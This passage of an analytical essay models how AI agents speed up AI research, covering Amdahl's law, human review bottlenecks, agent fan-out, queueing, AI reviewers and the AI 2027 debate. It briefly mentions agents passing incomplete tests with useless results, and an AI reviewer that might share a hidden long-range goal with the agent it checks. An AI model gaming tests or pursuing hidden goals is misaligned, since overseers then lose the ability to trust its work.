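Published figures show human effort per unit of work falling, which both Liang and a critic would expect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while its coding agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Another Anthropic study found that the agent completed about 20 actions before needing human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Neither study tested whether effort is proportional to size, which would require giving one agent tasks of very different sizes and timing the people directing it.

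How human effort grows with project size matters most for large projects. Human work is 20% of the original 200 hours, so the speedup couldn't exceed 5 even if everything else took no time. If human effort is proportional to size, the same cap applies to a project a hundred times as large. If it grows more slowly, large projects can speed up more than small ones.

### How often someone has to check

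Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and one failure spoils the result. A 100-step task then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To keep the chance of success between checks above some target *R*, someone has to check the work at least once every log *R* / log *p* steps, rounded down, where *p* is the success rate per step. Liang uses a target of 80%.

| Success per step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps between checks | Checks per 1,000 steps |
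| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 250 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | about 45 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | about 4 |

The checks catch a failed stretch early so that the agent can redo it, but they don't make the agent more reliable. At an 80% success rate per attempt, a stretch takes 1.25 attempts on average.

Liang cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99% to 99.9%) takes roughly equal engineering effort, and concludes that the number of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve. But the formula implies a much faster fall. Each nine makes the interval between checks about ten times longer, so if Karpathy is right, each one removes about nine-tenths of the remaining checks for roughly the same effort. The number of checks is still proportional to the length of the task, as Liang says, but it can become very small.

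Real failures also don't compound exactly as the formula assumes. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes November 2025 data on requests made through Anthropic's programming interface. Claude succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. If every hour of work had an independent 60% chance of success, five hours would succeed only 8% of the time. Agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, and people may only hand over long tasks they expect to go well. Claude also judged its own success by reading the transcripts, which makes the exact figures doubtful.

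The same data suggest that human correction helps a great deal. Through the programming interface, success fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimates that on its chat website, where people can correct course as they go, success would fall to 50% on tasks of about 19 hours. People may bring different tasks to the two, so correction may not explain the whole gap.

### How many agents one person can direct

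The time between checks also limits how many agents one person can keep usefully busy. This number is the fan-out, and robotics researchers worked on it long before language models could do research. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related the number of robots a person can operate to how long each one stays active and how long each interaction takes. Applied to subtasks, the estimate is

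fan-out = (agent's working time / human time per subtask) + 1

If a subtask takes an agent 60 minutes to do and a person 10 minutes to instruct and check, the person can attend to six other agents while the first one works, for a total of seven. If a subtask takes the agent 15 minutes and the person 5, the person can run only four agents.

Shorter subtasks are easier to check, and a mistake in one spoils less work. But cutting an hour of agent work into four 15-minute subtasks raises the human time from 10 minutes to 20, so a person can direct only 3 hours of agent work per hour of attention instead of 6. Shorter subtasks would keep the fan-out at 7 only if the human time shrank in proportion, to 2.5 minutes each. This is hard because some of the human time is fixed per subtask, such as the time spent remembering what it was for. If remembering the context takes an extra 5 minutes each time,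 the fan-out drops from 7 to 5 for the long subtasks and from 4 to 2.5 for the short ones.

A project also needs enough subtasks that can run at the same time. In the duplicates project, dependencies between subtasks rarely allow more than two at once. Someone directing seven agents would have to spread them over several projects, and results from one project would wait while the person worked on another.

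### How queues grow

The fan-out estimate assumes that agents finish at evenly spaced moments. In practice, two results sometimes arrive together, and one has to wait. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes results in order. Results arrive at random, and review times vary widely around their average. The average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is then

average review time / (1 − share of the time the reviewer is busy)

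For a review that takes 10 minutes on average:

| Reviewer busy | Minutes from arrival to end of review |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 95% | 200 |

Delays grow faster and faster as a reviewer nears full capacity, because a busier reviewer has less free time to catch up after several results arrive at once.

Writing the filter, launching the runs and comparing the scores are on the critical path in each round of the duplicates project, which makes thirty reviews over ten rounds. If the reviewer is busy with other projects half the time, each result waits 10 minutes for review, which adds 5 hours. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, each waits 90 minutes, which adds 45 hours, or three-quarters of the time that all the training runs take.

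The model overestimates the delay when one person directs a fixed set of agents, because an agent that is waiting can't send more work. If seven agents each work for an average of 60 minutes per task, each task needs an average of 10 minutes of the person's attention, and these times vary as widely as in the model, the person is busy about 81% of the time. Each result waits about 16 minutes, and the agents together do 4.9 hours of work per hour, compared with 6 in the fan-out estimate.

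A team can shorten the important waits without reviewing faster. Suppose a reviewer is busy 90% of the time and spends 30% of the time on critical-path reviews. Always putting those reviews at the front of the queue cuts their average wait from 90 minutes to about 13. Other reviews then wait about 129 minutes, which does no harm if nothing depends on them soon. If two reviewers are each 90% busy, sharing one queue instead of keeping separate ones cuts the average time for a result to be reviewed, including the wait, from 100 minutes to 53.

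Adding reviewers also adds coordination work, however. Liang's model of a team adds coordination time for each person, and that time grows with the agents' output. In Liang's example, when agents produce ten times as much, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but the task still takes 55 units of time, down from 100. The result depends heavily on coordination time, without which the same formula gives 32 units. Liang chose these numbers for illustration and didn't measure them.

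### Evidence from companies and laboratories

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, gives the most detailed account of people directing agents. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study drew on employment records, usage data, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, agents working under employees' direction logged six times as many hours as the employees did, and 19 times as many in research organisations. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for the agents' output.

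*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spend about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would speed up such a session only 1.25 times, while instant human answers could speed it up as much as 5 times. The 80% figure probably overstates the loss to research, because a session can sit open while its owner is in a meeting or directing another agent, and waiting on a task off the critical path doesn't delay the project. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

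Hochstein also describes how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, where a week's output would take longer to read than the 168 hours in a week. The engineering figure amounts to more than 6 million words per person, and someone who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of them. Much of that text is probably drafts and intermediate notes that nobody needs to read, so 424 hours isn't a measure of necessary review, but employees there can't check the work by reading all of it.

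Employees spend a growing part of their time setting up, directing and supervising agents, which the study calls meta-work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some employees have tried to automate it with agents that sort requests from other agents or review their output. The sorting is hard because agents are bad at signalling urgency. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who announce an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. A team that has worked out its critical path can use it to order reviews, however urgent a request sounds.

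Output still rose a lot. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that code commits (saved changes to a program) per engineer went up 5.1 times. But commits measure how much code people and agents produced, and somebody has to check the extra code. Anthropic also sells the agents it studied, and it may not be a typical company, since one employee described "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything.

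The company's hiring suggests that orchestration is the scarce skill. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise. The share of junior employees among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of the experienced engineers it now relies on for judgment.

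Human review becomes the limit sooner in research that has no experiments to wait for. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they can't say how much of the rest is correct or new.

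They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half (46%) of the scientists who gained time from AI spent over a quarter of that time checking the results. Christopher's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey of 6,000 office workers, which found that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but that they spent more than six hours checking, fixing and rerunning its work. Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute behind that survey. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study that followed a company's "2x mandate" over time, describes the same problem. People reported their own time in both surveys, and neither survey measured whether projects finished sooner.

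### Ways to reduce the review load

A team can reduce human work by having machines do some of the checking, having people check less of the work, or spending less time on each subtask. Automatic tests save the most when somebody can state exactly what a correct result looks like. The planted-copies test in the duplicates project can run a thousand times without a person, but a filter that deletes useful worked examples would also pass it, since nobody planted any of those.

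Even a formal proof needs some checking by people. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to check it. Independent review of the 166-page report was still incomplete weeks later, partly because mathematicians have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claim in ordinary mathematics.

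Liang is inconsistent about how much human effort tests can save. Liang says that even perfect tests don't reduce the work of specifying a task, because knowing whether a result is right doesn't tell you what the right result is. But Liang's formula for tasks with automatic checks cuts that work by up to 80%. Either claim can be true, depending on how fully the test captures what the person wants. A complete test can serve as the specification, because an agent can keep trying until it passes, but an agent may pass an incomplete test with a useless result.

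Sampled review, in which a person checks only some of the results, takes little human work to measure how reliable an agent is on one kind of subtask. If a reviewer checks 299 randomly chosen results and finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the agents produced ten thousand results or a million. This weakens Liang's assumption that checking has to grow with the task. But a project ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower to have the same chance of being entirely right, and confirming that rate means checking about ten times as many results without finding an error.

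Sampling also does little to check the results nobody read. Experienced users of Claude Code combine it with watching the agent work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each action, they step in when something looks wrong, which catches only the mistakes that are visible while the agent works.

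AI review can cover every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira had each result reviewed by a fresh agent that had not done the work. The main risk is that the two agents are similar and miss the same mistakes. If an agent misreads "remove duplicates" as "remove similar documents", another copy of the same model may well misread it the same way. The copy could also share a hidden long-range goal, but decomposed research relies on step-level training to guard against that, so AI review mainly has to catch honest mistakes.

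Suppose agents return 100 results, 5 of them wrong. A person takes 10 minutes to review a result and catches 90% of errors. Automatic tests catch 60%, and the agents fix those failures themselves. An AI reviewer catches 70% of errors but also flags 10% of correct results. The figures are invented, and the table leaves out the time needed to write the tests.

| Method | Human minutes | Wrong results accepted |
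| --- | --- | --- |
| Person reviews everything | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Person reviews one in five at random | 200 | 4.1 |
| Automatic tests only | 0 | 2 |
| AI reviewer, then person reviews what it flags | 130 | 1.9 |
| Tests, then AI reviewer, then person reviews what it flags | 112 | 0.7 |

Combining tests with an AI reviewer comes close to full human review and takes about a ninth of the human time. But this assumes that the AI reviewer is as good at finding the errors the tests missed, which are likely to be subtle, as it is at finding others. If it catches only 30% of them, 1.5 wrong results get through, three times as many as with full human review. Random sampling would let a team find out whether its AI reviewer was catching 30% or 70% of these errors, though it performs poorly in this table.

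Written standards reduce the time spent specifying subtasks. Suppose 6 of the 10 minutes needed for each instruction are spent repeating the same details, such as which test to use and how to report chance variation. Writing them down once might take 2 hours and would save 5 over the project's fifty subtasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew the field better, which suggests that experts should write the standards. But a mistake in a standard affects every subtask that uses it. If the training text contains questions from the maths test, all ten rounds will produce misleading scores, and each result will look fine to a reviewer who checks it against the standard.

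Larger subtasks raise the fan-out and reduce interruptions. If an agent succeeds on 99% of steps, checking every 22 steps takes about 5.7 reviews per 100 steps of accepted work, including reviews of failed attempts, and the agent does 1.25 times as much work as it would if nothing failed. Checking every 100 steps takes only 2.7 reviews, but the agent does 2.7 times as much work as it would if nothing failed. If computing is cheap and a reviewer can judge the final result quickly, checking every 100 steps saves about half the human time. If the reviewer has to read every step, it takes more than twice as much human time. Tests and larger subtasks therefore work best together. A team with neither good tests nor a quick way to judge results should keep its subtasks short and accept a lower fan-out.

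These methods save time on specifying, checking and correcting, but they barely reduce the hour people spend choosing the next question in each round. Those hours add up to 10 of the project's 40 human hours. A team can spread each hour over more experiments by running larger batches, but to remove it the team would have to let an AI system choose the question. Developers therefore have a reason to try that.

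## Calculating the speedup of a whole research programme

Coding, waiting and human work can all speed up at once, each by a different amount. Amdahl's law extends to this case. Let *f*ᵢ be part *i*'s share of the original time, and let that part become *s*ᵢ times faster. Then

speedup = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ/*s*ₙ)

The shares add up to 1. A part has an *s* of 1 if its speed doesn't change, and an *s* below 1 if it gets slower, as review might when agents produce more code.

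In the 200-hour project, coding and analysis take 0.5 of the time, planning and review 0.2, and waiting 0.3. Suppose agents make the coding and analysis ten times faster, shorter runs halve the wait for the chain of experiments, and human time on planning and review falls from 40 hours to 4. The project then takes 0.5/10 + 0.2/10 + 0.3/2 = 0.22 of its original time, a speedup of about 4.5.

| Changes so far | Coding and analysis (hours) | Planning and review (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
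| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 1 |
| Coding and analysis ten times faster | 10 | 40 | 60 | 110 | 1.8 |
| Chain halved as well | 10 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Human time cut to 4 hours as well | 10 | 4 | 30 | 44 | 4.5 |

Each change speeds up the project more once the team has made the others. Cutting human time to 4 hours in the original project would take it from 200 hours to 164, a speedup of 1.2. If the team makes the same cut last, the project goes from 80 hours to 44, a speedup of 1.8. Taken alone, the three changes give speedups of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.6, while making all three gives about 4.5. A company that tries each change alone could easily conclude that the last two make little difference.

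The last row also assumes that people hand over most of the work of choosing the next question, because that work takes 10 of their 40 hours and the row leaves them only 4. If people keep those 10 hours and hand over the rest, the project takes 50 hours and the speedup is 4. Handing over most of the choosing as well saves only 6 of those 50 hours, 30 of which are spent waiting. Who does the choosing affects the speedup more when experiments are shorter. If the team also cut the waiting to 5 hours, the project would take 25 hours if people kept the choosing and 19 if they handed most of it over, for speedups of 8 and 10.5.

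### Planning the next round while experiments run

These totals assume each part finishes before the next begins. A team could save time by guessing the result of a run while it is still going, planning and coding the next round on that guess, and launching it as soon as the run ends. Once agents have sped up the coding, this preparation takes about 5 hours (1 of coding and 4 of human work), which fits within the 6-hour run.

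If every guess is right, only the first round's preparation adds to the length of the project, which takes 5 + 60 = 65 hours instead of 110. Each wrong guess adds 5 hours, because the team has to prepare again. With half of the nine guesses wrong, the project takes about 88 hours. Unlike a speculative experiment, planning ahead needs no extra computing, but those wrong guesses waste about 18 hours of human work. The 65-hour figure is a best case, since somebody still has to read each comparison after the run ends.

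| Changes so far | Hours with parts end to end | Hours with the next round always ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding and analysis ten times faster | 110 | 65 |
| Each run cut to 3 hours as well | 80 | 53 |
| Human time cut to 4 hours as well | 44 | 31 |

Overlap changes which improvements are worth making, because when the parts of a round overlap fully, the longest part limits the pace. If each round is prepared during the previous run, halving the runs from 6 hours to 3 saves 12 hours, compared with 30 without overlap. The 5 hours of preparation now takes longer than the run, so the machines sit idle until the next round is ready. If the runs had stayed at 6 hours, cutting human time from 40 hours to 4 would have saved less than 4 hours.

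People could also have planned ahead without agents, which would have cut the project to 146 hours with coding at its original speed. Compared with that baseline, the 65-hour project is 2.2 times faster rather than 3.1. Estimates of AI's effect should exclude the time saved by better scheduling.

### When the mix of work changes

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the two-part law to science as a whole but calls this a simplistic analysis, partly because it keeps the mix of work fixed. A team chooses its mix partly by how long each kind of work takes. When coding was slow, it made sense to run another experiment rather than spend a day getting more out of the last one. If coding takes almost no time, the team can analyse every run in more detail or test an idea on a toy model first, and so skip some full runs that were never strictly necessary.

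Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (the Greek letter sigma). If one kind of work gets 1% cheaper relative to another, the team uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. If the team can move its time freely between parts, and σ is the same for all of them, Amdahl's law becomes

speedup = (*f*₁*s*₁^(σ−1) + *f*₂*s*₂^(σ−1) + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

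At σ = 0 the mix can't change, and this is the several-part law again. At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, but values close to 1 approach the product of each *s* raised to the power of its share. For the 200-hour project, where coding and analysis are half the work:

| σ | Coding and analysis 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
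| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No cap |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No cap |

When σ is below 1, the speedup is always capped. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly, the speedup is (1 − *p*)^(−1/(1−σ)). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same ceiling for AI research and calibrates the model with a σ of 0.61. At that value, the ceiling is about 5.9 if half the tasks are automated and about 370 if nine-tenths are, compared with 2 and 10 under Amdahl's law. So even a fairly modest ability to change the mix raises the ceiling greatly once AI does most of the work.

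Reaching the ceiling takes a lot of AI labour, which runs on a limited stock of chips. If the chips can do the work of nine researchers for each human one, research can't exceed ten times the human-only level, even if AI can do every task. Tadepalli concludes that AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if AI's share of the tasks and its work per chip both grow fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations this happened 49% of the time, and work per chip was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it can't show whether a chain of experiments would limit research first.

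Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also traces AI's effect on a research field to the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are, which match *p*, *s* and σ. Any of the three can change. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. AI can also shorten the parts that look fixed. If agents cut the running time of the training program in the duplicates project by 20%, they would save 12 of the 60 hours of waiting. But a decomposed programme deliberately keeps people in charge of orchestration, which limits how far *p* can rise.

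### More research instead of earlier results

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with a faster computer rarely run the same problem in less time. They run a bigger problem in the same time. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had measured speedups of over 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by letting the problem grow with the machine. Gustafson's law holds the time fixed:

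scaled speedup = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *s*

Here *p* is the share of time spent on the accelerated part after the change. Suppose the duplicates team still takes 200 hours and spends 100 of them on coding and analysis, but gets ten times as much done in those 100 hours. The scaled speedup is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, because the same work would have taken 1,100 hours before the change.

That is far better than Amdahl's 1.8, but it measures work done, and it holds only if the extra coding needs no extra waiting or review. The team might come close to meeting that condition by testing ten filters in each round instead of one, with enough machines to run them all at once. But when searching for the best value of one setting, running ten tests at once is only about 3.5 times as fast as running one at a time. Gustafson's law suits a company that wants as many findings as possible by the end of the year,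 while Amdahl's law is closer to the truth for a company that needs the answer to one long chain of questions.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

The substitution that matters most for AI research is between labour and computing power, since agents will supply a great deal of the former. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a company's research effort with the constant-elasticity formula

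*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is the computing power used for research, *L* is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing. At σ = 1 this becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). As σ approaches 0, whichever input is scarcer sets the effort. With equal weights and computing power held fixed, adding labour multiplies research effort by:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
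| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The top row shows a smaller speedup than the 1.8 that Amdahl's law gave for ten times faster coding. In the 200-hour project, the machines sit idle for 140 hours while people code, plan and review, so faster coding shortens that idle time. The formula used here fits a company whose machines are always busy.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by buying so much more computing that its share of their spending rose, computing and labour are substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

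They then estimated σ assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those experiments keep getting bigger, so the price of each one rose faster than wages even as raw computing got cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

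So the same data support both the top and the bottom row of the table. There are also only 27 observations, from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate is also doubtful, because if raw computing were the right thing to count, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so reversed it. I can't see a good reason to trust either number, especially for a thousandfold increase in labour, which no company in the data came near.

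### The dispute over AI 2027

The largest speedups anyone has forecast in detail come from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Its forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help or more computing power, and then how much AI would accelerate the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a 2025 post, lists the median estimates. Dividing each stage by the speedup available when it begins gives a rough version of the forecast:

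| Stage | Without AI's help | Speedup at the start | With AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

The post objects that speedups this large require AI to accelerate almost everything. A speedup of 250 is impossible if more than 0.4% of the work stays at its old speed. In a 95-year stage, 0.4% is less than five months of work. AI research includes many activities besides running experiments, such as collecting data and designing evaluations, and some will be harder to automate than others.

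*AI 2027* had anticipated this. It describes a hypothetical AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, the AI could still more than double the pace by choosing much better experiments. In the duplicates project, for example, if better choices cut the ten rounds to five, the project takes 100 hours instead of 200, although no part of a round is any faster. Amdahl's law misses this gain because it holds the number of rounds fixed. The post replies that better choices won't ease every bottleneck, and that choosing well is an advanced skill which AI will probably acquire late.

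The strongest reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that the post had misinterpreted the milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher beats people at every task that would otherwise hold research back, so no slow human task remains. In the comments, the post's author had imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, with AI no better than people at ten of them. Those ten would cap the speedup at 100. A commenter replied that if AI is as good as people at those ten and works 30 times faster, the cap rises to 3,000. On this view, only something outside the AI's own work, such as computing power, can hold the research back.

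*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts the point and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. The author's doubt shifted to how long the milestones would take to reach, since an AI with no weak spots is much harder to build. Another open question was whether AI could make far better use of the same computing power. One commenter guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as a typical one, and that an AI twice that gap above the best employee would use it 100 times as well as that employee. This extrapolates well beyond anything observed.

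Greenblatt's reply works for full automation but not for decomposed research, where people still do the orchestration and the hours they spend on it stay in the total however good the agents become.

### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, another 2025 post, approaches the question from the other direction, by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip:

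| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company today | A mix, as at a leading AI company | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

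AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. It argues that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold, and its best guess is 20 times. AutomatedCorp's extra staff count for little in this comparison because the post assumes that the benefit of more workers shrinks steeply, so a fiftyfold increase over NormalCorp's staff is worth about the same as a fivefold increase over SlowCorp's.

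Amdahl's law doesn't have this symmetry. In the 200-hour project, labour takes 70% of the time and waiting 30%. If all the labour were 50 times slower, the project would take about 35 times as long, but if it were 50 times faster, the project would speed up only 3.2 times. For labour that is 50 times faster to give a tenfold speedup, waiting could take no more than about 8% of the original time.

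The post answers objections of this kind by imagining aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have the same computers. They would spend under 1% of the same project waiting, so thinking at human speed would make their research enormously faster. The post argues that people should expect similar gains unless they have some way of knowing that they are near the limit and the aliens aren't. It adds that computing for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. However, teams can measure the share of their time spent waiting, which is one way of knowing how near the limit they are.

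Some commenters questioned the comparison itself. One argued that research is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, not by raw computing, and that this number hasn't grown ten-million-fold. This is the same idea as Whitfill and Wu's −0.10 model. The commenter doubted that anyone could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, giving up roughly four years of algorithmic progress in exchange for much faster research.

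Another critic noted that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish a normal training run in its week. Today's methods were developed for today's ratio of people to chips, so a company suddenly given a very different ratio would do worse than one that had developed under it. This weakens the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, because part of SlowCorp's loss has no matching gain at AutomatedCorp. A third commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought 10 more likely than 20. Someone also suggested replacing the competing intuitions with toy models of which discoveries depend on which, as in critical path analysis. The post's defenders doubted that this would add much to looking at how parallel AI research already is.

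### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where participants disagreed in these ways, and they sort the participants' expectations into four models. In the explosion model, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In the fizzle model, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to keep the gains compounding. In the Amdahl's law model, some activities are hard to automate and limit the overall pace. In the expanding pie model, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

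The several-part formula can represent three of these. In an explosion every *s* keeps rising, under Amdahl's law some stay near 1, and an expanding pie adds new terms to the sum. It can't represent a fizzle, because it measures the time a fixed piece of research takes and has no term for how much that research is worth.

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the matter, since each side can explain it away. When an AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a bottleneck, while people who expect fast progress see poor software that will soon be fixed. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress see momentum, while sceptics say those tasks were easy to specify and check. Among other indicators, the workshop proposed tracking whether researchers at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of hard-to-automate work as the old kinds disappear, which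 would help to distinguish two of the models.

### Research effort that nobody can divide

Most models of accelerating AI research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects this assumption. Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

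Trammell therefore defines effective research input as the smaller of two quantities: the raw supply of labour and computing, and the amount that current "parallelization technology" can divide into useful tasks, coordinate and recombine. In the duplicates project, the experiments add up to 120 hours and the critical path is 60 hours, so the team can use at most two machines on average, and a third would increase the raw supply but not the effective input.

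What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research input, the usual models hold, and progress explodes whenever they predict that it will.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

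History is a poor guide to which case applies. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways of using them, so past growth mostly shows what happens below the ceiling. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have.

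The argument concerns only the number of researchers. Smarter AI that is better at choosing experiments could speed up research without more parallel work. Trammell also doesn't claim that the ceiling will limit research in practice, since hardly anyone has measured it. One proposed test is to give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period and see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

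In decomposed research, the orchestrator divides the work and recombines the results, so the maximum speedup depends heavily on who or what fills that role. A person who can keep at most seven agents usefully busy gains nothing from an eighth until better tests, clearer standards or longer subtasks let them manage more.

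## Comparing the calculation with measured speedups

In the 200-hour project, faster coding and analysis gave a speedup of 1.8, and shortening the other parts as well raised it to 4.5. AI companies publish little about how the hours of their own projects divide between coding, waiting and human work, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for them. The companies and outside researchers have instead measured how many hours agents work, how much code people produce, how long single tasks take, how many experiments a team runs, and how fast new models improve. The results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because these measures would differ even for a single project.

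### One project, five measurements

Suppose agents make coding and analysis ten times faster in the 200-hour project. The team can finish the same work sooner, or it can test ten versions of the filter in each round instead of one. Assume planning and review take 4 hours per round either way, and there are enough machines to run all the versions at once.

| Measure, compared with before | Same work, finished sooner | Ten filters tested per round |
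| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for one coding task | 10 times faster | 10 times faster |
| Code written per day | 1.8 times as much | 10 times as much |
| Experiments run per day (one per filter) | 1.8 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Agent hours per human hour (none before) | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Time to finish the project | 1.8 times faster | 1 to 3.3 times faster |

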